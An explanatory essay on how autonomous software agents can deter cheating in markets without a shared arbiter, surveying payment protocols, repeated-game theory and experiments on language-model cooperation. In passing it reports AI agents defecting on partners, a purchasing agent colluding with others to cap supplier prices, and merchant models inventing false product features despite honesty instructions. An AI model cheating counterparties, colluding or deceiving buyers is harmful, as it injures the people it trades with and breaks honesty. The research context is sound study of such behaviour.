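# Retaliation and sanctions among autonomous agents in markets without a shared arbiter

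## Trade between software agents when no one can enforce the deal

A software agent is a system that takes economic actions, such as making an offer, sending a payment or delivering a file, without a person approving each one. Every agent has an owner, the person or firm that it acts for and that bears its gains and losses. The counterparty is the agent on the other side of a deal, together with its owner. Many agents now entering commerce run on large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, so they can bargain in ordinary language over almost anything a person could describe.

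Software agents face an old problem of trade, which is that one party usually has to perform first, and the other can then take the benefit and withhold what it owes. A buyer's agent can download a dataset and never pay for it, or a seller's agent can take the money and send an empty file. Game theorists call this kind of cheating "defection."

Human traders rely on a shared arbiter, a body that all parties to a trade accept or must obey, and that can decide a dispute and enforce the decision. Courts do this, and so do marketplaces that can refund a buyer from a seller's balance. Card payments are probably the most familiar case. When a customer disputes a charge, the bank that issued the card reverses the payment, investigates, and resolves the claim within weeks, according to *The Chargeback Gap* by the payments vendor Spark. Such reversals cost merchants $33.79 billion worldwide in 2025.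 A merchant who ships empty boxes can therefore expect to lose the payment, and much of the arbiter's effect comes from deterring such fraud before a dispute arises.

Without an arbiter, traders have to penalize cheating themselves. A sanction is any loss imposed on an agent for something it did. Retaliation is a sanction imposed by the victim, or by an agent that believes it is the victim. Deterrence means preventing an act by making the expected loss from it greater than the gain, so nobody has to carry out a threat that deters everyone.

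### Why the arbiter may be missing

Suppose a firm in Brazil runs an agent that buys weather data from another agent, whose owner is in Singapore and whose servers are in Ireland. No single court can cheaply enforce orders against both owners, and the buyer may know nothing about the seller except a digital wallet address. If the data cost forty cents, a lawsuit wouldn't be worthwhile even if both owners lived on the same street. Card payments are little help at that scale either. The developers of x402r, a proposed refund system for agents, argue that card fees make very small payments impractical, that agents cannot pass banks' identity checks on customers, and that the existing dispute process is too slow and messy. They have a product to promote, but a fixed fee of even thirty cents would take most of the revenue from a forty-cent sale.

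Their preferred alternative is the stablecoin, a digital token whose value follows an ordinary currency such as the dollar. Stablecoin transfers are final by design. Spark points out that this rules out false claims by buyers who received their goods, but also honest claims by buyers whose goods never came.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin, Leibo and colleagues (2025) describe a new economic layer in which agents transact "at scales and speeds beyond direct human oversight". An agent that closes one deal a minute closes about 30,000 in the three weeks a card dispute might take. A cheat could repeat the same trick on thousands of counterparties before anyone ruled on the first complaint.

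The agents' owners can still sue one another, regulators can still act against them, and lawyers are already arguing about who should pay. At a banking conference in November 2026, a New York enforcement attorney said that AI providers should bear the losses when their software exceeds its instructions, according to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026). Credit and debit cards also give shoppers different grounds for disputing an agent's purchase, so a buyer's position may depend on which card the agent used. PYMNTS's *When AI Agents Break the Rules, Who Pays?* (2026) considers a case in which a purchasing agent, told only to find the lowest price, agrees with other buyers' agents to pay suppliers no more than a set amount. The agent's owner could then be in breach of competition law even though no person made the agreement.

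The absence of an arbiter is a matter of degree. Two agents that work for the same company have a common boss who can settle a dispute, while agents trading through anonymous wallets have almost no one to turn to. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) that agents come to market with "no reputation to lose, no court to appeal to". This is a fair description of the software, but its owner usually has a reputation to lose and access to a court. In practice, the victim's recourse depends on whether they can find that owner for less than the deal was worth.

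### Agent commerce in late 2026

Anthropic has also run a small market of this kind with real goods, described in *Project Deal* (2026). For one week in December 2025, Claude agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in its San Francisco office. Claude first interviewed each employee for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy or sell and at what price. Each agent had a $100 budget. The agents posted listings on the office messaging system, haggled and closed deals without human approval. They made 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total, from more than 500 listed items. The employees then met and handed over the goods.

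That was one of four parallel runs of the market, and the only one whose deals the participants carried out. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most advanced model. In the other two each participant had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, when the median price was $12. The same buyer paid $65 for a broken folding bike when Opus was selling it and $38 when Haiku was. The participants did not notice the difference, and rated the fairness of the deals at 4.05 for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku on a scale from 1 to 7, with 4 as perfectly even.

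Bargaining well was not cheating in these runs, but an owner who cannot spot a bad price will probably also miss subtle cheating, such as a product slightly worse than the listing promised, and so be unable to punish it.

Enforcement was never in question in Project Deal. The owners were colleagues who met face to face, and their employer, Anthropic, settled the accounts afterwards with gift cards, so it was in effect the shared arbiter. The experiment is good evidence that agents can bargain for people, but it provides little evidence of how they would treat strangers. Anthropic concluded that policy and legal frameworks for such agents "simply don't exist yet". That slightly overstates the gap, since card disputes already cover some purchases by agents.

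Anthropic's *Project Swap* was a more controlled sequel, published in September 2026. Employees across six offices each brought in a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about their reading, and sent an agent onto a trading floor to find them a better one. Each person also ranked ten books so that the researchers could check how well the agent represented its owner. The agent ranked a pair of books in the same order as its owner 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The market fell short mostly because agents lacked information about their owners, and less because of how they traded. When the researchers re-ran the trading floors dozens of times with different models and instructions, the choice of model again mattered more than the instructions.

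Evidence from outside Anthropic is patchier. *Crypto Exchange unveils marketplace where AI agents can hire each other* (Ramesh, 2026) describes a cryptocurrency exchange's new marketplace, where agents hire one another, settle in very small payments and build lasting reputations. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and colleagues, 2026) lists consumer and office products in which different people's agents now meet, including a tool from the delivery company DoorDash that lets several people's agents fill one group cart. In the paper's four simulated settings, groups did worse when each user had a separate agent than when one agent served everybody. *Mastercard and Visa want AI bots at checkout* (Sataua, 2026) reports that shoppers hesitate to let software spend their money, but that this has not slowed the payment companies.

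### What payment systems offer when a deal goes wrong

The card networks have the most to offer because they already have an arbiter. According to the blog post *The Agent With Your Credit Card* (tianpan.co, 2026), Mastercard, Visa and American Express now issue credentials tied to a particular agent, which never holds the card itself. Each purchase carries a signed proof of what the cardholder delegated, with a spending cap, a list of permitted merchants and an expiry date. American Express has gone furthest on liability by committing to cover erroneous purchases by agents it has verified. *Payment giants battle the fear factor in agentic commerce* (Adams, 2026) reports that Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payments firm Ant International on a shared "know-your-agent" protocol for checking who stands behind a piece of software.

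Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, works with cards and stablecoins. According to its introduction, existing payment systems assume a human at the checkout and leave liability unclear when there is none. AP2 produces a record that someone approved a payment but leaves moving the money to any payment system, according to the payments vendor Eco. The current version, set out in *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, dates from April 2026 and uses two signed permissions, called mandates. One shows the merchant that the agent may buy a particular basket, and the other shows the payment side that the agent may pay for it.

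An owner who will be absent signs an open mandate that contains constraints and the agent's public key, a code that lets others verify the agent's signature. The agent assembles a purchase and signs a closed mandate for it. The merchant and the payment companies check the closed mandate against the constraints and return signed receipts. The agent may present another purchase under the open mandate only after it receives a rejection for the previous one, which stops it from using one permission several times.

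Together, these documents give a record that no signatory can plausibly deny in a dispute. Who decides the dispute, and by what rules, is "outside the scope" of the specification. Under an earlier version, a card network, a wallet operator or a government agency would adjudicate and place liability on the user, the merchant or the card issuer, according to *Protocol Deep Dive*, an anonymous report that quotes it. PayPal, which has written about how it could integrate AP2, also assigns accountability to those real-world parties and not to the agent. AP2 therefore provides strong evidence for resolving a dispute but relies on an existing arbiter to resolve it.

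A mandate protects an owner against a runaway agent and a merchant against an unauthorised order, but it does not establish that a parcel arrived or that a dataset was any good. The central point of *ADRP* (Stone, 2026), a proposed protocol for disputes between agents, is that cryptographic proof of an agent's actions does not prove that those actions satisfied the deal. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, which anyone may submit to the body that sets internet standards, so it binds nobody yet. The Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe, has much the same limit. *AP2 vs ACP vs x402*, a comparison by the vendor BlindPay, finds that all three protocols confirm an agent's permission to spend but that none reconciles what the agent actually spent.

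The third of them, x402, comes closest to trade with no arbiter. According to Stellar, a blockchain foundation that helps govern the standard, it lets any online service charge per request in cryptocurrency, with no account or billing system. In Fachler's description, the agent requests a resource, the server replies with a price, the agent authorises a stablecoin payment, and the server delivers. The buyer pays before seeing the goods, the payment is final, and the protocol has no refund procedure of its own if the goods turn out to be worthless.

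Developers are trying to add ways to dispute and refund payments. In 2025 Circle, the issuer of the stablecoin USDC, released a Refund Protocol that holds each payment in escrow for a short window, during which the customer can dispute it, according to Eco. x402r's developers propose refunds and arbitration for x402. Like bonds and mediators, escrow is a way to prevent cheating in advance, but someone must still decide who gets the money in a dispute.

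### One exchange as a prisoner's dilemma

A book swap shows what an agent can gain by cheating when nothing enforces the deal. Two owners each have a book worth 1 to them and 2 to the other. Their agents agree to exchange, and each must post its book before learning whether the other has. If both post, each owner has a book worth 2. If neither does, each keeps a book worth 1. If only one posts, the owner whose agent cheated has both books, worth 3 in total, and the other owner has nothing.

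| | B performs | B cheats |
|---|---|---|
| **A performs** | A gets 2, B gets 2 | A gets 0, B gets 3 |
| **A cheats** | A gets 3, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Game theorists call this pattern a prisoner's dilemma. If B performs, A gets 3 by cheating and 2 by performing. If B cheats, A gets 1 by cheating and 0 by performing. Cheating gets A exactly 1 more in both cases, so A doesn't need to guess what B will do. B faces the same payoffs. Two agents that each do the best for their owner therefore end up with 1 each, although each would have gotten 2 if both had performed.

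The CoopEval experiments found that current language models cheat in one-off games of this kind. Repeating the game does not always prevent this. When Anthropic had its agents play many rounds and let them talk to one another, they all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which lowered everyone's rewards.

### How large a sanction has to be

A sanction changes the choice if it takes away more than cheating adds. Write G for the gain from cheating, L for the loss that the sanction inflicts, and p for the chance that someone catches the cheat and punishes it. Cheating does not pay when

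p × L > G.

In the book swap, G is 1. If cheaters are punished half the time, the loss must exceed 2. If they are punished one time in ten, the loss must exceed 10, which is five times what an honest swap yields.

Under this condition, refunds alone may not deter cheating. Suppose an arbiter only undoes the deal, so that the cheat returns the victim's book and its payoff drops from 3 to 1. The cheat loses 2, and cheating remains profitable unless victims win their refund more than half the time. Where victims seldom notice or complain, deterrence requires a penalty larger than what the cheat took.

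Mistaken sanctions further raise the loss needed to deter cheating. If honest agents also suffer the sanction, with chance q, the condition becomes (p − q) × L > G. With p at one half and q at one quarter, the loss in the book swap must exceed 4, double the figure for a system that never punishes the innocent. A sanction that falls on honest and dishonest agents at the same rate deters no one, whatever its size. All of this assumes that the prospect of the loss influences the decision, either through the agent's own calculation or through an owner who chooses and instructs the software with that loss in mind.

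### What each kind of sanction needs

Without an arbiter, p and L depend on what other traders can do to a cheat. A victim can retaliate by withholding cooperation, but only if the two would otherwise trade again. Spreading word of the cheating extends the threat to partners the cheat has not met yet. This requires somebody to observe the cheating and report it truthfully, and the report must stay attached to an agent whose owner could open a new wallet in seconds.

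Exclusion, the refusal to trade with an agent, also requires coordination, because a cheat that loses only one customer loses very little. Costly punishment means giving something up to inflict a loss on another, so it requires money and someone willing to spend it, possibly on a stranger's behalf. Force requires the means to do harm, such as access to the cheat's computers or control of a service its owner depends on, but it doesn't require future dealings or anyone else's agreement.

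## Retaliation between repeat trading partners

The simplest way to retaliate is to stop honoring one's side of later deals, which requires no arbiter, witnesses or money. Suppose the agents in the book swap expect to trade repeatedly, with the same payoffs each time (2 each for an honest swap, 1 each if both cheat, and 3 for the cheater and 0 for the other if only one cheats). After each swap, they meet for another with probability δ, called the continuation probability. The expected total number of swaps is 1/(1 − δ), which is five when δ = 0.8.

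Cheating still brings in 1 more today, but the loss comes later, so its weight depends on δ. A payoff of 2 in the next round is worth 2δ today because that round may never happen, and a payoff of 2 in the round after that is worth 2δ².

### How much future a threat needs

The harshest form of retaliation is grim trigger: perform until the partner cheats, then cheat in every later round. An agent that cheats such a partner gets 3 once and 1 per round from then on, because its best reply to permanent cheating is to cheat as well. An honest agent gets 2 every round. Honesty pays at least as well when

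2 + 2δ + 2δ² + … ≥ 3 + δ + δ² + …

Cheating gains a trader 1 now and loses 1 in every later round. Those later losses add up to δ + δ² + δ³ + …, which equals δ/(1 − δ), and this is at least 1 when δ is at least 1/2. At δ = 1/2, two traders expect to meet twice on average, which is just enough for each to deter the other from cheating.

A milder plan is for both sides to cheat for a fixed number of rounds, k, and then return to honest trade. The cheat now loses 1 in each of k rounds, so the threat deters when

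δ + δ² + … + δ^k ≥ 1.

| Rounds of mutual cheating | Smallest δ that deters |
|---|---|
| 1 | none below 1 |
| 2 | about 0.62 |
| 3 | about 0.54 |
| no limit (grim trigger) | 0.50 |

One round never suffices, because a loss of 1 that might not happen cannot outweigh a certain gain of 1.

Tit-for-tat is the best-known rule of this kind. An agent following it performs in the first round and then copies its partner's previous move. Its retaliation can also end after one round, yet in the book swap it deters cheating when δ is at least 1/2, because the cheat can end the retaliation only by performing while the victim cheats, which in effect compensates the victim. The cheat gets 0 in that round instead of the 2 from honest trade, so the loss is 2δ rather than δ.

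These thresholds assume that the victim always notices cheating. If it notices only half the time, grim trigger needs δ of at least 2/3. The thresholds also assume that every deal is the same size. At δ = 0.8, future cooperation is worth 4, so an agent does better by cheating if the gain from cheating on a single deal exceeds 4. An agent that has been honest over hundreds of forty-cent purchases may therefore still cheat on a large one.

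For retaliation to work, losing this particular partner must also hurt the cheat. If the cheat can find an equally good partner that hasn't heard about the cheating, retaliation does it little harm. If its owner can open a new wallet, it can even trade with the same victim again without being recognized.

Retaliation is a weaker deterrent when both agents know which round will be the last. Neither can be punished later for cheating in that round, so both do best by cheating. Since they will cheat in the last round anyway, the threat of retaliation can't deter cheating in the round before it either, and the same reasoning runs back to the first round. Game theorists call this backward induction. A supply agreement with a fixed final delivery is therefore harder to protect by retaliation than one that either side expects to renew.

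### The folk theorem

Grim trigger in the book swap is a special case of a broader result called the folk theorem. If players care enough about the future, they can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the lowest payoff the others can force on it. In the book swap that payoff is 1, since an agent that always cheats never gets less. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) traces the case for patient cooperation to papers by Friedman in 1971 and by Fudenberg and Maskin in 1986. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CoopEval*, prove a version in which grim trigger can sustain any outcome that is better for everyone than an equilibrium of the one-off game, if δ is high enough.

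The folk theorem permits bad outcomes as well as good ones. Mutual cheating in every round remains an equilibrium, because an agent that expects its partner to cheat does best by cheating too. Unequal arrangements can also last. Suppose A's agent cheats in every third swap and B's agent tolerates it. A then averages 2.33 per round and B 1.33. Once δ is above about 0.83, B does better by tolerating this than by setting off permanent cheating, which would give it 1 per round. Price-fixing among competitors rests on the same logic. *Coopshift* (2026) distinguishes the outcomes that can be equilibria from the one the players actually reach, and the folk theorem covers only which outcomes can be equilibria.

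A threat must also be worth carrying out once somebody has cheated. In game theory, a subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of plans that nobody would gain by abandoning at any point, including after cheating. Grim trigger meets this condition because cheating is the best reply to a partner that will cheat forever.

Tit-for-tat's threat to retaliate is usually not credible. If two tit-for-tat agents are trading and one cheats once, they then take turns cheating each other. The victim gets 3, 0, 3, 0 and so on, which is worth about 8.3 at a discount factor of δ = 0.8. Overlooking the offence would restore the payoff of 2 per round, which is worth 10. A partner that can calculate this may cheat once and expect no response.

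Grim trigger, the rule of never again trading with a partner that has cheated once, is hard to uphold because both sides would gain from agreeing to start afresh. A partner that expects such an agreement has less reason not to cheat. Software agents may be better than people at keeping to the rule, since an owner can fix it in the agent's code beforehand and leave it alone, although the threat deters only partners that know about it. Grim trigger also ends a good partnership over one failed delivery that was nobody's fault, which is why more generous rules exist.

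### Axelrod's tournaments

In 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod ran a computer tournament in which programs with different strategies played the repeated prisoner's dilemma against one another. One strategy, tit-for-tat, never cheats first or more often than its partner, so it can never outscore its partner in a single match. It still won the tournament on total points, by getting decent results with many different partners.

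*Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) describes the traits that do well against a wide range of opponents. A strategy should be nice (it does not cheat first), retaliatory (it responds at once to unprovoked cheating) and forgiving (it returns to cooperation when the partner does). No strategy is best against every opponent, so a tournament result depends on who else enters. An agent in an open market does not choose its opponents.

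Singh (2025) repeated the exercise in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, with language models playing against 240 classical strategies. The models did about as well as the best of these strategies, and sometimes better. When an opponent switched strategy mid-game, the models responded within a few rounds.

### CoopEval: repetition against its alternatives

Tewolde and colleagues ran the most direct comparison so far between retaliation and other ways of getting agents to cooperate. They tested six models, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without step-by-step reasoning as two. The others were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, and Qwen3-30B. The researchers gave the moves neutral labels and told each model to maximise its own total points. Every combination of models played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions.

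One of the four games was the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the book swap. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each name a price, and each gains by undercutting the other. In the trust game, one player decides whether to invest more money with another, who decides whether to share the returns. In the public goods game, three players can contribute to a pool, which grows by half and is then split equally among them, whether or not they contributed.

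The researchers compared one-off play with several arrangements:

- Under repetition, the same players met again with δ = 0.8 and saw the last three rounds.
- Under reputation, partners changed every round, and each player saw its new partner's recent record. A fuller version added the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- Under mediation, players could hand their move to a program whose rules everyone knew. A well-designed mediator cooperates if everyone delegates to it and cheats on behalf of those who did if someone holds out.
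- Under contracts, players could agree on payments to one another that depended on what each of them did.

For mediation and contracts, the models themselves proposed the terms and voted on them. The scores across the four games are below, on a scale from 0 (everyone cheats) to 1 (everyone cooperates).

| Arrangement | Average score | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| One-off game | 0.07 | 0.02 |
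| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller records | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

In the one-off games, every model except GPT-4o cheated almost all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest of the six, cooperated in about half of its decisions outside the public goods game.

Contracts and mediation did better than repetition, but traders without an arbiter may lack anyone to enforce a contract's payments or a mediator they all trust. Repetition needs neither, so its figure of 0.59 is probably more relevant to two agents trading through anonymous wallets.

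The scores behind that average also vary widely. Rescaled in the same way, the repetition score was 0.89 in the trust game and 0.77 in the prisoner's dilemma, but only 0.36 in the traveler's dilemma and 0.33 in the public goods game. In a group of three, an agent that retaliates by withholding its contribution hurts the honest member as well as the cheat. GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen also made things worse by often cheating in the first round of both low-scoring games, when they had nothing to retaliate against.

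In the prisoner's dilemma, average payoffs stayed between 1.77 and 1.86 out of 2 when the researchers set δ to 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 and showed the models two, three or four past rounds. This is consistent with the theory, because all three values of δ lie above the thresholds derived earlier. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the models would stop cooperating if δ fell below those thresholds.

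Reputation scored lower than repetition, and giving the models fuller records lowered the score further. In principle, fuller records should help, because they let an agent distinguish a partner that cheated from one that was only punishing a cheat.

The "score after selection" comes from a simulation of owners switching to better-performing agents. All six models started with equal shares of the population, and over 1,000 steps those that earned more gained share. In one-off games this pushed out the more cooperative models, such as GPT-4o, and everyone's payoffs fell. In repeated games it had the opposite effect, and cooperation became nearly universal. This is encouraging, but the simulation included only six existing models, none of them built to find and exploit the others' weaknesses. Tewolde and colleagues leave purpose-built agents to future work.

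They also broke down each model's moves by what its partner had done in the previous round. With changing partners, the models punished readily, cheating 80–100% of the time against a partner that had just cheated. But they were poor at rewarding good conduct, and cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the last round than with partners that had no record at all. This gives a cheat another reason to open a new wallet.

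The models' written reasoning suggests calculation more than a sense of fairness. The reasoning for most decisions referred to the model's own payoff or the strategic equilibrium. Reciprocity appeared occasionally under repetition, mainly in responses from Claude and the reasoning version of Gemini, and never under reputation.

### Are language models forgiving?

Earlier studies seem to disagree about retaliation between repeat partners. Fontana and colleagues had Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 play 100 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against opponents that cooperated with a fixed probability. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were forgiving as long as the opponent defected less than 30% of the time. Llama 3 cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds unless its opponent always cooperated. No model was nice, forgiving and retaliatory at once in any condition.

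In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues paired GPT-4 with an agent that cheated in the first of ten rounds and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, even when the researchers relabelled the options or changed the cover story. It did go back to cooperating when told that other players sometimes make mistakes.

The two experiments differ in more than the models. GPT-4 knew that the game would end after ten rounds, so cheating in every round was the textbook strategy. The opponents in the other study moved at random, so neither forgiving nor punishing them could change what they did next. Neither experiment tested whether the threat of retaliation keeps a partner honest. All of these models have also long been superseded, and neither result is a reliable guide for an owner choosing an agent today.

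In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) described the outcome of the previous round to each model and asked for its next move, repeating each question 50 times. This gave them each model's whole rule for responding to the last round, including situations that might never come up in an actual game. When told that they had performed and their partner had cheated, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 cheated every time, while Llama 3.3 performed 13 times out of 50.

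The models differed more in whether they stopped retaliating. After a round in which both sides had cheated, Claude always went back to performing, Gemini did so 21 times out of 50, and GPT-4o, which was playing grim trigger, never did.

Claude's rule, Forgiver, punishes cheating for only one round, which the earlier calculation showed is too little. In this study, each agent scored 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual cheating, and an agent that cheated a cooperator scored 5. An agent that always cheats Forgiver alternates between 5 and 1. That averages 3, the same as honest trade, but the 5s come first, so cheating is better if there is any chance of the game ending. Pal and colleagues found that Forgiver is then no longer an equilibrium. It still won 12 of their 15 tournaments, but the entrants were the five models' own strategies, so this is little evidence of how it would do against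 a determined cheat.

The models also responded differently to the game's expected length. When the researchers raised the chance of the game ending after each round from 1% to 50%, Claude and Llama did not change their answers, while Gemini and GPT-5 became less cooperative, as the theory predicts.

A single sentence from the owner could affect an agent's cooperation more than the odds of meeting the same partner again. Adding "Maximize your own number of points" made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o cheat almost constantly. CoopEval gave its models much the same goal and still found plenty of cooperation between repeat partners, likely because its prompt also stated that partners would see each move and might respond to it. If so, an owner who wants an agent to profit from repeat business may need to remind it that it will deal with the same partners again.

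Repetition does not guarantee cooperation. *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026) finds that GPT-4o agents with selfish personalities generally cooperated less by the final round of a repeated game than in a one-off game.

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Not a Monolith*, tested retaliation by having four Chinese models write complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. A separate model turned them all into code so that differences in programming skill would not distort the comparison. The strategies were aggressive, cooperative or neutral, and they competed in simulated populations where successful ones spread. With the standard prompt and equal starting numbers, the share of runs in which aggressive strategies took over ranged from 1% for Qwen3-Max to 9% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with 33% expected by chance. Qwen's aggressive strategies never cooperated and earned less than half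 as much as its cooperative ones. This is good evidence that retaliation can make cheating unprofitable, at least when matches last 1,000 rounds and both sides' moves are always visible.

In the widest survey, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) measured cooperation rates for 25 models, ranging from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Human players in one-off prisoner's dilemmas cooperate about 37% of the time. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) similarly reports that each of twelve models either cooperated far more than people usually do or did not cooperate at all.

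Affonso also looked at games with a known last round, after which retaliation is impossible. Claude Opus 4.6 still cooperated 57% of the time in the tenth and final round. In each of the first nine rounds, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of its games, but it never cooperated in the tenth. A trader that judged it by those nine rounds would have lost on the last delivery. In the ten-round games that Pal and colleagues ran, only GPT-5 cheated at the end, and none of the five models cheated earlier, so full backward induction seems to be rare.

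The developers of most of the models in these studies have since released newer ones, including successors to the Claude, GPT and Gemini models in CoopEval, and there is little reason to expect the older models' behavior to carry over. Affonso found that cooperation fell from 50.3% to 1.5% across successive small OpenAI models but rose from 8.3% to 56.8% across Google's Flash models. Cooperation was back at 48.4% in the larger GPT-5.4. An agent that has learned how a partner responds to cheating may have to learn it again whenever the partner's owner changes the model.

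## How other traders learn who cheated

A single victim's retaliation does little harm to an agent with thousands of other possible partners. Reputation can turn those partners against a cheat too, but only if somebody reports the cheating and the partners believe the report and act on it.

### Distrust that spreads without records

Under some conditions, a market can deter cheating without any reports. *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (Kandori, 1992) gives an example in which agents meet in random pairs, cannot recognise one another, and know only their own experience. Each agent trades honestly until a partner cheats it, and from then on cheats everyone it meets. Its victims do the same, so cheating spreads through the market, a process game theorists call contagion, and eventually reaches the agent that started it.

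In the book swap, contagion deters cheating only if the market is likely enough to continue. Let δ now be the chance that the whole market lasts another round. After its first offence, a cheat can keep cheating agents that the distrust has not yet reached, which delays its punishment. In a market of four agents, honesty is the better strategy when δ is at least 0.69, compared with 0.50 for two permanent partners. In a market of 1,000, the number of distrustful agents can at most double each round, so the cheat has about ten rounds before it runs out of honest partners, and δ must be roughly 0.93. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, considers this kind of requirement quite permissive, because the market's expected life has to grow only slightly faster than the logarithm of the number of traders.

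Kandori's threat that victims will spread distrust by cheating their next partners may not be credible. An agent cheated in the first round of a large market can infer that almost everyone else is still honest, and cheating its next partner would speed up the collapse of a market it profits from. Pei (2023), in *Lecture 16*, explains that the threat is credible only when the victim loses a great deal compared with what the cheat gains. The loss required becomes implausibly large as the market grows. A single mistaken delivery would also end cooperation for good.

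Glenn Ellison's 1994 solution was a random amnesty. After each round all agents see the same random number, and if it is high enough they all return to honest trade. Ellison made amnesties frequent enough that an honest agent only barely prefers not to start cheating. Once distrust is spreading, one more distrustful agent makes less difference, so a victim does better by cheating too. The amnesties also limit the damage from small, independent errors.

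The fear of spreading distrust does not sustain cooperation in a large anonymous market if some agents always cheat, whether because of a bug or because their owners want them to. Takuo Sugaya and Alexander Wolitzky proved that if every agent has some fixed chance of being like this, however small, average payoffs in a large enough anonymous market end up close to those of universal cheating, however patient the other agents are. When a market already contains many cheats, one more hardly changes what everybody experiences, so the fear of spreading distrust deters nobody. Being able to recognise partners doesn't restore cooperation either, if any two agents meet too rarely to punish each other directly.

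Contagion is also a poor fit for ordinary buying and selling. A buyer that receives a worthless file from one seller gains nothing by turning away the next, who is probably honest. As Wolitzky explains, Deb and González-Díaz (2019) avoid this problem by adding a long opening phase in which nobody reacts to cheating, so that by the time agents are supposed to punish, they can believe distrust is already widespread. The proof is ingenious, but it is hard to imagine a purchasing agent following such a policy. Even when contagion works, traders learn only that someone has cheated, not who, so honest traders bear most of the punishment.

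### What a record has to show

A record of who cheated removes much of this difficulty. Kandori also showed that a community can sustain any mutually beneficial outcome if each agent carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that the community updates systematically. Biologists call the resulting behavior indirect reciprocity, in which one agent helps another because of how the other has treated third parties.

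Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund worked out in 1998 how widely traders must know such records. Suppose helping costs the helper c and gives the recipient b. In the book swap c is 1 and b is 2. Suppose also that agents help everyone except known cheats, and that each knows its partner's past with probability w. An honest agent then earns b − c per round. A cheat pays nothing and still collects b from partners that don't know its past, which averages (1 − w)b. Honesty pays better when

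w > c/b.

In the book swap, more than half of the cheat's partners must know what it did for reputation to deter cheating. If the book were worth only 1.1 to the other owner, more than 90% would have to know, so reputation gives little protection to trades with thin margins.

Agents must also care enough about future trade. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed a game in which agents alternate between giving and receiving help, never with the same partner twice. An agent gives up c now, hoping to receive b next round, so cooperation can last if δ, the weight agents place on the next round's payoff, is at least c/b. They proved that this holds even when only the recipient sees what the giver did, as long as recipients report truthfully. Universal cheating is also an equilibrium if everybody ignores the reports.

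The simplest kind of record, called first-order, counts only what an agent did. Suppose A meets B, a known cheat, and withholds its book to punish B. A first-order record shows only that A failed to perform, so A's next partner may withhold from A. An agent that wants to protect its record therefore does better by trading with cheats than by punishing them. A second-order record also takes the partner's standing into account, so A can refuse a cheat without damaging its own record, and under some rules A's record suffers if it helps one.

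These higher-order records work best when everyone agrees about who is in good standing. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) recounts a 2018 study by Hilbe and colleagues in which some of the best-performing higher-order rules became unstable when observers had private, noisy and incomplete information. In the example, a trader that never heard about B's cheating sees A's refusal as unprovoked and lowers A's standing. It later disagrees with the others about any trader that refuses A. CoopEval's language models had a related problem and cooperated less when they saw fuller records.

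### Gossip between language models

Zhu and colleagues also tested whether language models would build reputations by talking. After each encounter, the recipient sent a public message about the giver in one of five tones, ranging from praise to harsh criticism. The researchers tried eight setups, counting DeepSeek-V3.1 with and without step-by-step reasoning as two, and told the agents to pursue their own long-term interest.

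Without gossip, cooperation was zero in six of the eight setups, and the highest rate was 36%, for GPT-4o mini. With gossip, it ranged from 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100% for DeepSeek with reasoning. When the agents knew which round would be the last, the reasoning models mostly refused to help even when agents could gossip, as backward induction predicts. Cooperation also dropped sharply when agents could send only a 0 or a 1 and had not agreed on what the digits meant.

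The researchers then added two attackers that never helped, praised each other and slandered everyone else. Most models still earned more than the attackers, because they compared the messages with their own experience and discounted those that did not fit. The result is encouraging, but each agent made only four decisions about whether to help, kept the same name throughout and could gossip for free, and real markets can lack all of these conditions.

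### Cheating that goes unreported

A victim may not report being cheated, because writing a review takes some effort and mostly benefits strangers. The victim also has to realise it was cheated, and language models are rather gullible buyers.

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, had language models act as merchants and write listings for products from real catalogues. Under competitive pressure, 63–80% of the attributes the models added were false, despite instructions to be honest. Buyer models then chose between an honest listing and the same listing padded with invented features. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash picked the padded one at least 95% of the time.

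In this simulation, the marketplace's only evidence about a product is buyers' complaints. Some misled buyers complain, and a few satisfied buyers complain by mistake. The researchers assumed that buyers question trusted sellers less, so a misled buyer is about 4.6 times less likely to complain about a seller with the best possible reputation than about one with the worst. A penalty proportional to complaints is therefore lenient toward the most trusted liars. It also punishes honest sellers, who lost 9% of their sales under the study's flat penalty.

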